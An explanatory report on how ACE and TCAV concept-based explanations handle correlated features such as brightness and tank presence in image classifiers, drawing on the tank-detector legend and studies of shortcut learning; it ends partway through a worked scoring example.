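# How ACE and other concept-based explanations handle correlated features in images

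## What is the tank problem, and what is an explanation by concepts?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "tank" and "no tank". Most are neural networks, whose rules come from training instead of being written by hand. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the scores match the labels on a collection of example pictures. The finished network may classify very well and still be opaque, because people can't interpret those numbers.

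Concept-based explanation techniques describe what a classifier relies on in terms people recognise, such as "wheel" or "stripes", rather than pixel by pixel. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the best known, ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which finds concepts without human labels and scores how much each one matters. A problem arises when two properties of the pictures nearly always occur together, because a classifier could be using either or both and give much the same answers on ordinary pictures. The usual illustration is a story about the US Army.

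### The story and its sources

In the version of the story that Neil Fraser (1998) put online, the Pentagon wants a computer to spot tanks hiding behind trees. Researchers take 100 photographs of trees with tanks behind them and 100 of trees alone, set aside half of each group, and train a neural network on the rest until it sorts them perfectly. It also sorts the set-aside photographs perfectly, so it cannot simply have memorised its examples. The Pentagon, still suspicious, commissions new photographs, and on those the network's answers are random. Eventually someone notices that the original tank photographs were all taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

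Fraser conceded that the story might be apocryphal. *Detecting Tanks* (Jeff Kaufman, 2015) traces it to a 1992 essay by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which calls it a "legend" from the early days of neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, repeated the story almost word for word in a book the same year but dropped the word "legend". Neither cites a source. In the Dreyfus version, the tanks are out on the sunny day.

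The writer Gwern has done the most thorough search for the story's origin. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from each decade, and they differ in nearly every detail. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The network tells the photos apart by clouds, by the angle of the shadows after lunch, or because one roll of film was developed darker than the other. None of the versions leads back to a report or a named experimenter.

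In the 1960s, Laveen Kanal's group at Philco-Ford did build a small layered classifier to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal and Randall published on it in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough that the Army agency funding it made the final reports classified. Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure. The group's preliminary study also describes a filter that keeps edges and discards absolute brightness, so Gwern doubts that the system could have learned to use brightness.

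The other is a recollection by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he described a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up afterwards and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not report that anyone checked. Gwern's essay proposes that the talk was Kanal and Randall's and that retelling turned Fredkin's suggestion into a finding. This is a good guess, but Fredkin did not name the speaker in his email.

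The tank story is probably a legend, but dataset bias, the general fault it warns about, is real. Thomas Dietterich, whom Gwern quotes, had student workers photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box and therefore one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier used the bubbles instead of the insects to tell the classes apart. On a larger scale, *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained networks to identify which of three big image collections a picture came from. They were right on 84.7% of held-out pictures, where guessing would give about 33%, so even large and varied collections have distinctive patterns that a network can detect.

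Gwern still thinks the story exaggerates the danger, and cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a car detector's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when it was tested on images from another collection. That drop is bad, but much smaller than the one in the legend.

### Four kinds of photograph

The running example follows the Dreyfus version, in which the photographs with tanks are bright and those of empty forest are dark, and uses Fraser's training set of 50 photographs of each kind. The two properties that matter are darkness, meaning that the picture as a whole has low luminance, and tankiness, meaning the visible evidence that a tank is there. The word "tankiness" comes from Leask, Armstrong and Gorman at the company Aligned AI, who later built a deliberately biased tank dataset.

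| | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| **Tank** | 50 | 0 |
| **No tank** | 0 | 50 |

With two cells empty, the correlation is perfect. The rules "answer *tank* if there is a tank" and "answer *tank* if the picture is bright" give the same answers for all 100 photographs, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them. The photographs in the vault don't help, because they come from the same two cells. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes more generally that a shortcut can stay hidden as long as the held-out images share the training correlation, and cause errors only once the model is in use.

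Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, call a training set of this kind diagonal, because all its images lie on the diagonal of such a table. They prove that any setting of a network's weights that classifies every cell perfectly by colour also solves the diagonal set without error, and so does any setting that classifies every cell perfectly by shape. No setting belongs to both groups, because the two rules contradict each other off the diagonal. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network classifies by colour or by shape.

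More often the correlation is partial, and the two cells contain few images instead of none. Waterbirds, a standard test set for this problem, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. *ExMap* (2024) gives the training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95%, and would misclassify only the 240 whose background doesn't match the bird.

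Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure how much information a cue gives about the label in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. If there are two equally common labels and the cue matches the label with probability p, their formula reduces to 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Brightness in the table above carries 1 bit, the maximum. It would carry about 0.71 bits if it matched the label 95% of the time, and 0 bits if it matched 50% of the time.

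They also measured how classifiers behave as a feature becomes more strongly correlated with the label. They drew handwritten digits in ten textures, matched the texture to the digit with probability p, and trained a simple classifier on each of ten fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks. They then tested the classifiers on digits drawn in the wrong texture.

| Texture matches digit (p) | Accuracy, same correlation as in training | Accuracy, texture and digit in conflict | Answers that follow the texture, in conflict |
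|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (chance) | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 0.50 | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 0.75 | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 1.00 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

The second column shows what an ordinary test would report, and it improves with each row while the classifier gets worse at recognising digits. Digit recognition falls most steeply between 0.75 and 1.00, which suggests that a modest number of mismatched images helps a lot. The textures are artificial and only the last stage of each system was trained, so the exact figures should not be applied to photographs of tanks.

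### What goes together, and what the model relies on

People often confuse the question of which features occur together in the photographs, which anyone can settle by counting, with the question of which feature a trained network relies on. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output.

*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. A label Y and an attribute A are spuriously correlated in the data when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). In the tank table, the chance of a tank is 0.5 overall and 1 among bright pictures, so brightness meets this definition. The model may rely on only some of the attributes that meet it, so a correlation in the training set shows only that the model might use that attribute.

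Networks favour some cues over others even when all of them predict the label equally well. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on simple drawn shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on all combinations of these cues. The networks relied mainly on colour. When the test labels followed colour, accuracy was close to 100%. When the labels followed any other cue, two of the three network types scored one in three, the rate expected from guessing. Scimeca and colleagues argue that cues with short descriptions correspond to far more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to produce a network that relies on such a cue.

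A network can even rely on a cue that predicts the label less well than another. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They showed a network images containing a circle and a square, with each object's colour partly predicting the label. The network relied more on the larger object, and if the size difference was big enough, it did so even when that object was less predictive.

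Brightness is a very simple cue that affects every pixel, while a tank behind trees covers few, so a detector would probably learn brightness. Gwern gives reasons to expect the opposite from a modern system. Engineers commonly standardise brightness before training and vary it at random during training, and they usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million other photographs. Both arguments are about what a detector is likely to learn, so one has to examine a particular detector to find out what it has learned.

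Both questions come up in ACE's own results. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training photographs of the class "basketball" and found a player's jersey in 48 of them. ACE, run on a network trained on such photographs, ranked jerseys above the ball. Only the ranking is a claim about the network. The count makes that claim believable, but it would have been the same if the network had relied only on the ball.

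### From heat maps to concepts

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in the numbers from the layer before and passes on new ones. The numbers a layer produces for one picture are called that layer's activation. A layer of 512 neurons turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space of 512 dimensions. In the later layers, pictures that people find similar tend to lie near each other. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that colours can be detected from activations throughout a network, while people and objects are detected more accurately in the later layers.

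*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) separates attributional methods, which trace a prediction back to parts of the input, from concept-based methods, which search the activations for high-level patterns. Feature attribution, the older and more familiar approach, scores every pixel or region of a single image for its part in the prediction and shows the scores as a heat map. The score is often the derivative ∂h/∂x of the class score h with respect to the pixel x. Gwern mentions a 2017 demonstration on a photograph of a tank, in which the heat map highlighted the tank itself, and covering the treads affected the classifier while covering the sky did not.

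A heat map of this kind marks a region of the image but doesn't identify the property there that the network responds to. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) give the example of an astronaut on the Moon whom a network labels "shovel". The heat map shows which region drove the answer but doesn't explain the mistake. Their concept-based method suggests that the network had picked up "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to shovel snow.

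The gap is wider still with the tank detector. If the map highlights the hull, those pixels contain both the tank's shape and the sunlight on its armour, and the map can't show which of them the network used. If the network has learned only brightness, so that its score is w times the average of all N pixel values plus a constant, then the derivative is w/N at every pixel and the map is flat. A flat map ought to worry an engineer, but it wouldn't identify brightness as the cause, because a network that had learned a colour cast could produce the same map.

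A heat map can be enough to reveal a shortcut when the shortcut and the object occupy different pixels, as with Dietterich's bubbles. Even then, people may misread it. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a caption printed at the bottom, then tested each network on caption-free pictures to establish whether it relied on the caption or the picture. They showed heat maps to 50 people, who chose the right one of the two answers 52% of the time and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This should have been an easy case because the caption and picture were in separate places, whereas darkness and tankiness share every pixel of the tank.

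A concept is a property that people can recognise across many images. A method is given a concept, or finds it, as a set of examples, such as a few dozen photographs of striped things for "striped". Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are hard to define precisely and ask for three qualities instead. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, they should resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should be necessary for correct predictions of the class. For instance, they say that the object is necessary and the background colour is not. This is true of a classifier that works as intended, but one that had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks would need the background colour and not the object.

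An explanation by concepts can show what the network recognised as well as where in the image it was. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes an image of an ox that a network misclassified as a dalmatian, and attributes more than half of the dalmatian score to the concept "spotted". ACE finds concepts by cutting up the images of one class and grouping the pieces that the network represents similarly.

Aligned AI, the company behind the rebuilt tank dataset, has a different method called the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, which *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) also shortens to ACE. That algorithm searches for alternative rules that fit the same labels and trains a model to follow them, whereas the 2019 method describes a classifier that has already been trained. This report uses ACE only for the 2019 method and calls Aligned AI's algorithm by its full name.

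## How does ACE find concepts and score them?

ACE takes a trained classifier and a set of images from one class, such as 50 photographs of police vans, and returns a ranked list of concepts for that class. Each concept is a group of image fragments, such as 40 close-ups of tyres, with a score between 0 and 1 for how much the concept matters to the class.

With earlier concept-based methods, a person had to think of a concept and collect examples of it before testing whether it mattered. Ghorbani and colleagues object that people may pick the wrong concepts, and that the number of possible concepts is unlimited. The researchers in the tank story would presumably have tested for turrets and tracks long before they thought to test for clouds.

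ACE aims to find concepts with three qualities: meaningfulness, coherency (the examples resemble each other) and importance, which the paper calls "saliency". A patch of stripes is meaningful, unlike a single pixel, and a meaningful fragment should also mean much the same thing to different people.

These aims are loose. In the published reviews, a reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, called the requirements ill-defined, noting that "car" is certainly a meaningful concept although cars can look very different. In practice, ACE uses one component for each aim. A segmentation algorithm produces the fragments, a clustering algorithm groups them, and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method Kim and colleagues had already published, scores the importance of each group.

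### Cutting up the photographs and grouping the pieces

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier. It was trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked 100 of the classes at random and took 50 training photographs from each. They found that 50 were enough, probably because the typical parts of an object appear in most photographs of it.

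ACE first uses the SLIC algorithm to divide each photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It runs SLIC three times on each photograph, to get 15, 50 and 80 patches. With 50 photographs per class, that makes 145 patches per photograph and 7,250 per class. The coarsest segmentation tends to isolate whole objects, while the finer ones tend to isolate parts and textures.

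SLIC has no information about objects, so a piece may contain half a wheel and some road. Neural networks that outline objects would separate them more cleanly, but they need more computation, and most can't segment one image at several resolutions. Ghorbani and colleagues accepted some meaningless pieces in return for speed and relied on the clustering step to remove them.

The classifier accepts only images of a fixed size, so ACE enlarges each piece to that size without preserving its proportions and pads it with a mid-grey of value 117.5, which Inception-v3 treats as zero. The network then processes the piece like any other image, and ACE records the activation at mixed_8, a late layer. Two pieces count as similar if their activations are close in straight-line distance. Ghorbani and colleagues judged mixed_8 the best compromise between matching textures, which earlier layers do better,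 and matching objects.

A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the 7,250 points into 25 clusters. It starts with 25 provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried another algorithm, affinity propagation, which typically produced 30 to 70 clusters that they then had to merge.

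In each cluster, ACE keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre and discards the rest as outliers. It also discards whole clusters that are too rare or too small to represent the class. The published rules work out as follows for 50 photographs.

| Photographs that contribute pieces to the cluster | Size the cluster needs to survive |
|---|---|
| 26 or more | any |
| 13 to 25 | more than 50 pieces |
| 12 or fewer | more than 100 pieces |

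"Size" must mean the size before trimming, since a cluster trimmed to 40 pieces could never exceed 50. The average untrimmed cluster has 290 pieces, so most clusters probably survive. The rules are meant to remove clusters such as one for an unusual kind of grass that appears in only one police-van photograph. That photograph supplies 145 pieces, and more than 100 would have to be grass for the cluster to stay. ACE will therefore usually miss a feature that occurs in only a few of the photographs, even if the network relies on it there.

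### From a group of pieces to a direction

At this stage ACE has grouped similar-looking pieces but has no evidence that any group matters to the classifier. It uses TCAV to score the groups. Let f(x) be the activation that an image x produces at the chosen layer, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns this activation into the logit for one class. A logit is the raw score that the network computes before converting its scores to probabilities.

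TCAV represents a concept by a direction in activation space, the concept activation vector or CAV. To find it, the method takes the activations of the concept's examples and those of some counterexamples, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Such a classifier computes

v · f(x) + b

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is positive on one side of a flat boundary and negative on the other. The list v, scaled to length 1, is the CAV. It is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the examples.

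Kim and colleagues' implementation fits a linear support vector machine, which finds a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the average activation of all the images, concept examples and random photographs together, from the average of the concept examples, then scales the result to length 1. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the striped examples average (4, 6), and an equal number of random photographs average (1, 2). The average of all the images is then (2.5, 4). Subtracting it from (4, 6) gives (1.5, 2), and dividing by the length of that vector, 2.5, gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8).

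Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that the subtraction and the support vector machine give the same direction under strong assumptions, including that each set of activations forms a round Gaussian cloud. On real networks the two directions usually agree fairly well, but they can differ greatly. In one layer of one network, the support vector machine separated examples from random images with 95% accuracy, while the subtraction reached 55%, barely better than guessing.

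A CAV exists even for a meaningless concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted each CAV to 120 images, using layers of Inception-v3 that have 206,169 neurons on average. With so many more dimensions (one per neuron) than images, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two sets of images, including two random ones. A better check is the boundary's accuracy on images not used to fit it. For Inception-v3, this was 93%, averaged over layers and over the concepts in a hand-labelled collection.

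Even a CAV that passes this check may represent more than the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues fitted one to ImageNet photographs labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were all pinstripes, probably because the people in the photographs wore suits and ties. When they used a CAV fitted to photographs of female models to sort pictures of neckties, women wearing neckties ranked highest. A CAV captures whatever distinguishes its examples from its counterexamples, so a CAV for a job also captures the clothes people usually wear in that job.

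### The TCAV score

The next step is to measure how the class score changes when an image's activation moves slightly along the CAV. Kim and colleagues define this sensitivity as the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h(f(x)) gives the rate at which the class score changes as each neuron's activation rises. In the two-neuron example, suppose the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. For another photograph the gradient might be (1, −1). Then S = −0.2, and the same step lowers the score.

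The TCAV score for a class is the fraction of its images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

If 40 of 50 zebra photographs have positive sensitivities, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of S counts, so a sensitivity of 0.0004 raises the score as much as one of 0.4. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the network's decision. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the magnitudes, but they preferred a number that is easy to interpret.

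Because random images also yield a CAV, Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They fit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random images, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. Meaningless CAVs should average 0.5 over many runs because, if both sets of images are random, swapping them reverses the CAV and turns a score of q into 1 − q. They also halve the usual significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. A concept can pass by scoring consistently below 0.5, in which case moving towards it lowers the class score for most images.

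The test does remove some meaningless results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

Repetition is necessary because the CAV depends heavily on the random images. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted CAVs for the same 60 concept images against 30 different random sets and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For Inception-v3, the average was 0.34, an angle of about 70 degrees. Some of this variation comes from randomness in the fitting procedure. Their subtraction method reached a similarity of 0.80.

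A larger random set stabilises the CAV more than the score. *α-TCAV* (2026) reports that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number N of images grows, but that the variance of the TCAV score may not. In experiments with striped, zigzagged and dotted textures, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off. One proposed explanation is that a tiny change in the CAV can still flip the sign for a group of borderline images. An analyst therefore has to average over many random sets rather than rely on one large set.

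The instability does not seem to seriously affect ACE's results. When Schmalwasser and colleagues reran ACE on Inception-v3, they found similar concepts whichever way they computed the CAVs. For the lionfish, a striped fish, stripes were among the most important concepts both times, with scores of 0.73 and 0.78.

### Which counterexamples ACE uses

A CAV depends on what the examples are compared with, so ACE's choice of counterexamples matters. Ghorbani and colleagues do not specify the counterexamples and refer to the TCAV paper, where the usual choice is a set of random photographs. Their code, *ACE*, also uses random images. According to its README, the user prepares folders named random500_0, random500_1 and so on, each with 50 to 500 images drawn at random from the dataset. The README recommends more than 20 such folders, and the sample command uses 40, far fewer than the 500 runs that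 Kim and colleagues describe.

The README also asks for a folder of random images named "random_discovery", which probably supplies a meaningless concept for comparison. In *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) adapted the ACE code to their own network. They describe a test that compares CAVs for the real concept with CAVs fitted to two random sets.

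ACE compares enlarged fragments of photographs with whole, random photographs from ImageNet. Fragments for the concept "basketball jersey" differ from the random photographs in their shiny fabric, but also in the players' skin, the lighting of a sports hall, the grey padding and the blur of enlargement. The CAV may reflect any of these differences.

For related concepts, Kim and colleagues propose the relative CAV, which uses examples of one concept as the counterexamples for another. The counterexamples for "striped", for instance, could be dotted and meshed textures. Whatever the two sets share should then largely cancel out. A relative CAV between jerseys and balls would test more directly which one matters, but ACE's standard procedure does not include it.

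### What people made of the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency with a quiz. Thirty people looked at six images at a time and picked the one that was conceptually different from the others. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions on concepts that ACE had found and 15 on concepts from Broden, a dataset labelled by hand, in mixed order. On average, they got 14.9 of the ACE questions and 14.6 of the Broden questions right, while guessing would have given 2.5 out of 15. Both scores are so close to perfect that the difference between them means little, but they show that ACE's groups are about as coherent as groups that people made.

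Another questionnaire, given to 30 people, tested whether ACE's concepts were meaningful. Each question showed four fragments of one ACE concept and four random fragments from images of the same class, and participants chose the more meaningful set. Over 15 questions, they chose the ACE concept 95.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers.

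The naming result is weaker than it first looks because people can describe the same fragments as different concepts. For one group of fragments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the pictures, but they are different claims about what the classifier recognises. ACE does not help choose between them because it does not name its clusters. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, point out that somebody has to inspect the clusters by hand. A person who labels a group of fragments "wheel" is adding an interpretation, and a high TCAV score for the group does not confirm that the label is right.

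### What the classifier did with the concepts

The remaining experiments tested the concepts' importance by changing images and checking the network's predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the same 100 classes, cut them up as before, and matched each piece to the nearest concept. They then built images up from their most important concepts, or removed those concepts. The top five concepts alone restored about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

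This is better evidence than a gradient, because the network's answers actually changed. But removing a concept here means removing all its pixels. Removing the lionfish's striped spines, for example, also removes their colour, outline and shading. If the network then fails, something in those pixels mattered, but the experiment can't show which property it was. Important concepts may also simply cover more of the picture. Ghorbani and colleagues removed concepts in random order for comparison, but this only partly controls for differences in size.

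They also tested whether the network could recognize a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 images by scattering fragments of the four most important concepts at random over a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly in 20 of the classes, including "zebra" and "liner", and more than 40% in over half of the classes. The paper gives the rate for random guessing as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%. The conclusion still holds, since 40% is 400 times the corrected rate.

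Ghorbani and colleagues connect the result with other evidence that such networks rely more on local textures than on an object's overall shape. A jumble of zebra stripes is enough for the network to classify an image as "zebra". For the classes below 40%, either the arrangement matters more or the four concepts leave out something the network relies on, and the scores alone don't show which.

No one knew in advance what the network relied on in any of these experiments. Ghorbani and colleagues could check that ACE's concepts looked sensible and that the highest-ranked pixels affected the network's answers, but they had no correct ranking to compare with ACE's. In their caption experiment, which tested TCAV alone, Kim and colleagues used accuracy on caption-free pictures as an approximate right answer. The TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely for the two classes they report, cabs and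 cucumbers. The original ACE paper has no comparable test.

### Jerseys, asphalt and leaf shadows

Ghorbani and colleagues examined ACE's rankings to learn about Inception-v3. Many matched common sense. For police vans, the "police" lettering was important and the asphalt under the van was not. A less obvious result was that, for carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

ACE's most surprising ranking was for basketball, where the players' jerseys came first, ahead of the ball. Nearly every training photograph that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey, so they concluded that the network had learned to rely on the correlation between jerseys and basketball.

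Asphalt's low score makes this more convincing. According to the same paper, asphalt appears in almost every police-van image, so ACE does more than count how often something appears with the class. One plausible reason asphalt scored lower than jerseys is that it appears under every kind of vehicle and doesn't help distinguish a police van from a taxi, while jerseys rule out most of ImageNet's other classes.

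But the explanation for jerseys is still a guess. Ghorbani and colleagues did not report testing the network on basketballs without players, or on players in jerseys without a ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 photographs inspected, so at most two could have shown what the network does without one. The ranking is a reason to run such a test, but whether a high TCAV score alone shows that the network relies on a concept is a separate question.

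Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar puzzle when they repeated a TCAV experiment on ladybirds. In the later layers of GoogLeNet, "striped" was more important than "zigzagged" for the ladybird class, although ladybirds have spots. The researchers suspect that the stripes are blades of grass, which appear in many ladybird photographs. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Amara and colleagues deliberately used ACE to look for such habits. They trained an Inception-v3 network on PlantVillage, a collection of 54,323 leaf photographs in 38 classes of healthy and diseased plants, and it reached 95% accuracy on test images. For black rot, patches with disease spots scored well above unaffected parts of the leaf, as they should. Other high-scoring concepts came from outside the plant. Some were pieces of background, which was light purple behind apple leaves with scab and a darker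 grey-brown behind tomato leaves with spider mites. Others were shadows that the leaves cast on the background. In the classes that the network recognised worst, most of the top concepts came from the background.

These results resemble the tank story, including the role of lighting. Amara and colleagues interpret them as biases that the network has learned, and a classifier that diagnoses scab from a purple tabletop would be useless in an orchard. But they did not test whether swapping the backgrounds or erasing the shadows changed the predictions, so they have the same kind of evidence as there was for the jerseys.

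### Limits that Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge

A failure in any component of ACE can spoil the result. Segmentation may cut through an object, clustering may group unrelated pieces, and pieces that the network represents similarly may not look similar to a person. Ghorbani and colleagues found some incoherent concepts, but these were rare, and none was among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes. The reviewer who disliked the three aims was more concerned, and warned that if the extracted concepts are bad, nobody can use them to debug the model.

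ACE may also list what seems to be one concept several times. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or ACE should have merged them. Duplicates complicate any ranking because three versions of "ocean" near the top push other concepts down.

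Ghorbani and colleagues used the same settings for every class, but they suggest tuning the number of segments and similar settings for each one, since a landscape may contain fewer concepts than a street. They tested ACE only on images, where neighbouring pixels are easy to group into meaningful units, and left text and other data for later work.

ACE can find only concepts that are groups of pixels, which is its most serious limit for the tank problem. SLIC can cut a wheel or a jersey out of a photograph, but the darkness of a whole picture is not confined to one region. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that more abstract concepts are hard to extract automatically.

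## What would ACE report about a tank detector that had learned darkness?

Nobody seems to have published ACE results for photographs of tanks, so this section infers the answer from how the algorithm works. The closest military research uses radar. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews studies of MSTAR, a late-1990s collection of radar images of military vehicles. In one of these studies, removing the clutter (the echoes from the ground around the vehicle) cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Masking the vehicle cut it to 27%, so the ground mattered almost as much as the vehicle.

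This detector has learned only darkness, so it labels dark pictures "no tank" and bright ones "tank", whatever is in them. Real networks also learn to use brightness as a shortcut. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, after brightening 20% of the images in one group. When they brightened every test image, one network's accuracy fell from 79% to 46%.

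They also found the true direction of brightness in activation space by comparing each X-ray's activation with that of its brightened copy. With this direction in place of a CAV, the network's TCAV score was 0.46 away from the neutral value of 0.5, almost the largest gap possible. TCAV can therefore detect a reliance on brightness if it is given the right direction, but ACE would have to find that direction itself from pieces of photographs.

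### Finding the concepts

ACE works on one class at a time. For the class "tank", it cuts up only the 50 photographs with tanks, and all of those are bright.

In a hypothetical layer with two neurons, one measures brightness and the other tank shape, each from 0 to 1. Pieces of hull average (0.8, 0.9) and pieces of sunlit leaves average (0.7, 0.1). The squared distance between these averages is 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.65, and brightness contributes only 0.01 of it. Clustering will therefore separate hull from leaves. It won't produce a cluster for brightness, because hull, leaves and sky are all bright. An engineer who looked at 40 sunlit pieces of hull would probably label them "tank" without investigating further.

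Even if the photographs varied more, ACE would have trouble identifying darkness, because each piece it cuts from a photograph contains only its own pixels. A pale rock from a gloomy photograph and a grey rock from a sunny one may look much the same once they are cut out.

Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) ran into a similar limit in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*. They tested ACE on networks that classify microscope images of skin tumours, using faults they had planted. They left out one fault from earlier research, in which the label depended only on the tissue at the centre of the image, because ACE shows pieces of images but not where they came from.

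ACE's results could still hint at brightness indirectly. If enough of the photographs include sky, ACE may return a cluster of sky pieces, and a high score for "sky" could make an engineer think of the weather. This would work best in Fraser's version of the story, where the tanks sit under cloud and the sky pieces would all be grey. It would work badly for photographs taken among trees, which show little sky.

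An earlier layer might also help, since earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures. Ghorbani and colleagues found a cluster for the colour blue even at a late layer. But blue patches stand out from the rest of a photograph, whereas brightness hardly distinguishes one part of a sunny scene from another. An earlier layer would be more likely to separate sunlit surfaces from shaded ones.

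The most promising change would be to cut up photographs from both classes together. The standard procedure doesn't do this, and the instructions for the *ACE* code specify one folder of images from the class to be explained. Dark leaves from the empty forest might average (0.2, 0.1). Their squared distance from the sunlit leaves would then be 0.25, all of it from brightness. With 25 clusters, ACE could well return two clusters of leaves that differ only in brightness.

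### What the grey padding does

Enlarging a piece leaves its average brightness about the same, but filling the rest of the frame with grey changes the average brightness of the whole frame. The grey has a brightness of about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect on the frame's average.

| Piece | Brightness of the piece | Share of the frame it fills | Average brightness of the frame |
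|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit hull | 0.80 | 60% | 0.66 |
| Sunlit gun barrel | 0.80 | 20% | 0.53 |
| Hull on a dark day | 0.20 | 60% | 0.30 |

The padding shrinks the gap between a bright and a dark hull from 0.60 to 0.36. It also makes the gun barrel look darker than the hull, although both are equally bright, because the barrel is thin and leaves more grey around it. A detector that responds to average brightness would therefore respond partly to the outline of each piece.

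Sauter and colleagues found that their networks treated the outline of the grey padding as a feature of the tissue, so ACE returned clusters that seemed random, and some scores favoured the wrong class. The problem disappeared after they trained the networks on images with random parts covered in grey. Someone who has to examine a finished detector and can't retrain it can't use this fix.

Later papers raise the same objection. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrugge, 2025) criticises ACE for having to fill in the area around each segment. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues) warns that padding may introduce bias and artefacts, and instead cuts out rectangles, which need no padding.

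### Scoring the hull

For the scoring step, suppose that the detector's tank score is

h = 2 × brightness

The gradient of h is (2, 0) for every photograph, because tank shape has no effect on the score. The hull pieces average (0.8, 0.9), and these values already include the effect of the padding. Let the random counterexamples average (0.2, 0.1), like the dark photographs of empty forest. Suppose also that the CAV follows the difference between the two averages:

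(0.8, 0.9) − (0.2, 0.1) = (0.6, 0.8)

This vector already has length 1, so it is the CAV. The sensitivity is

S = 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2

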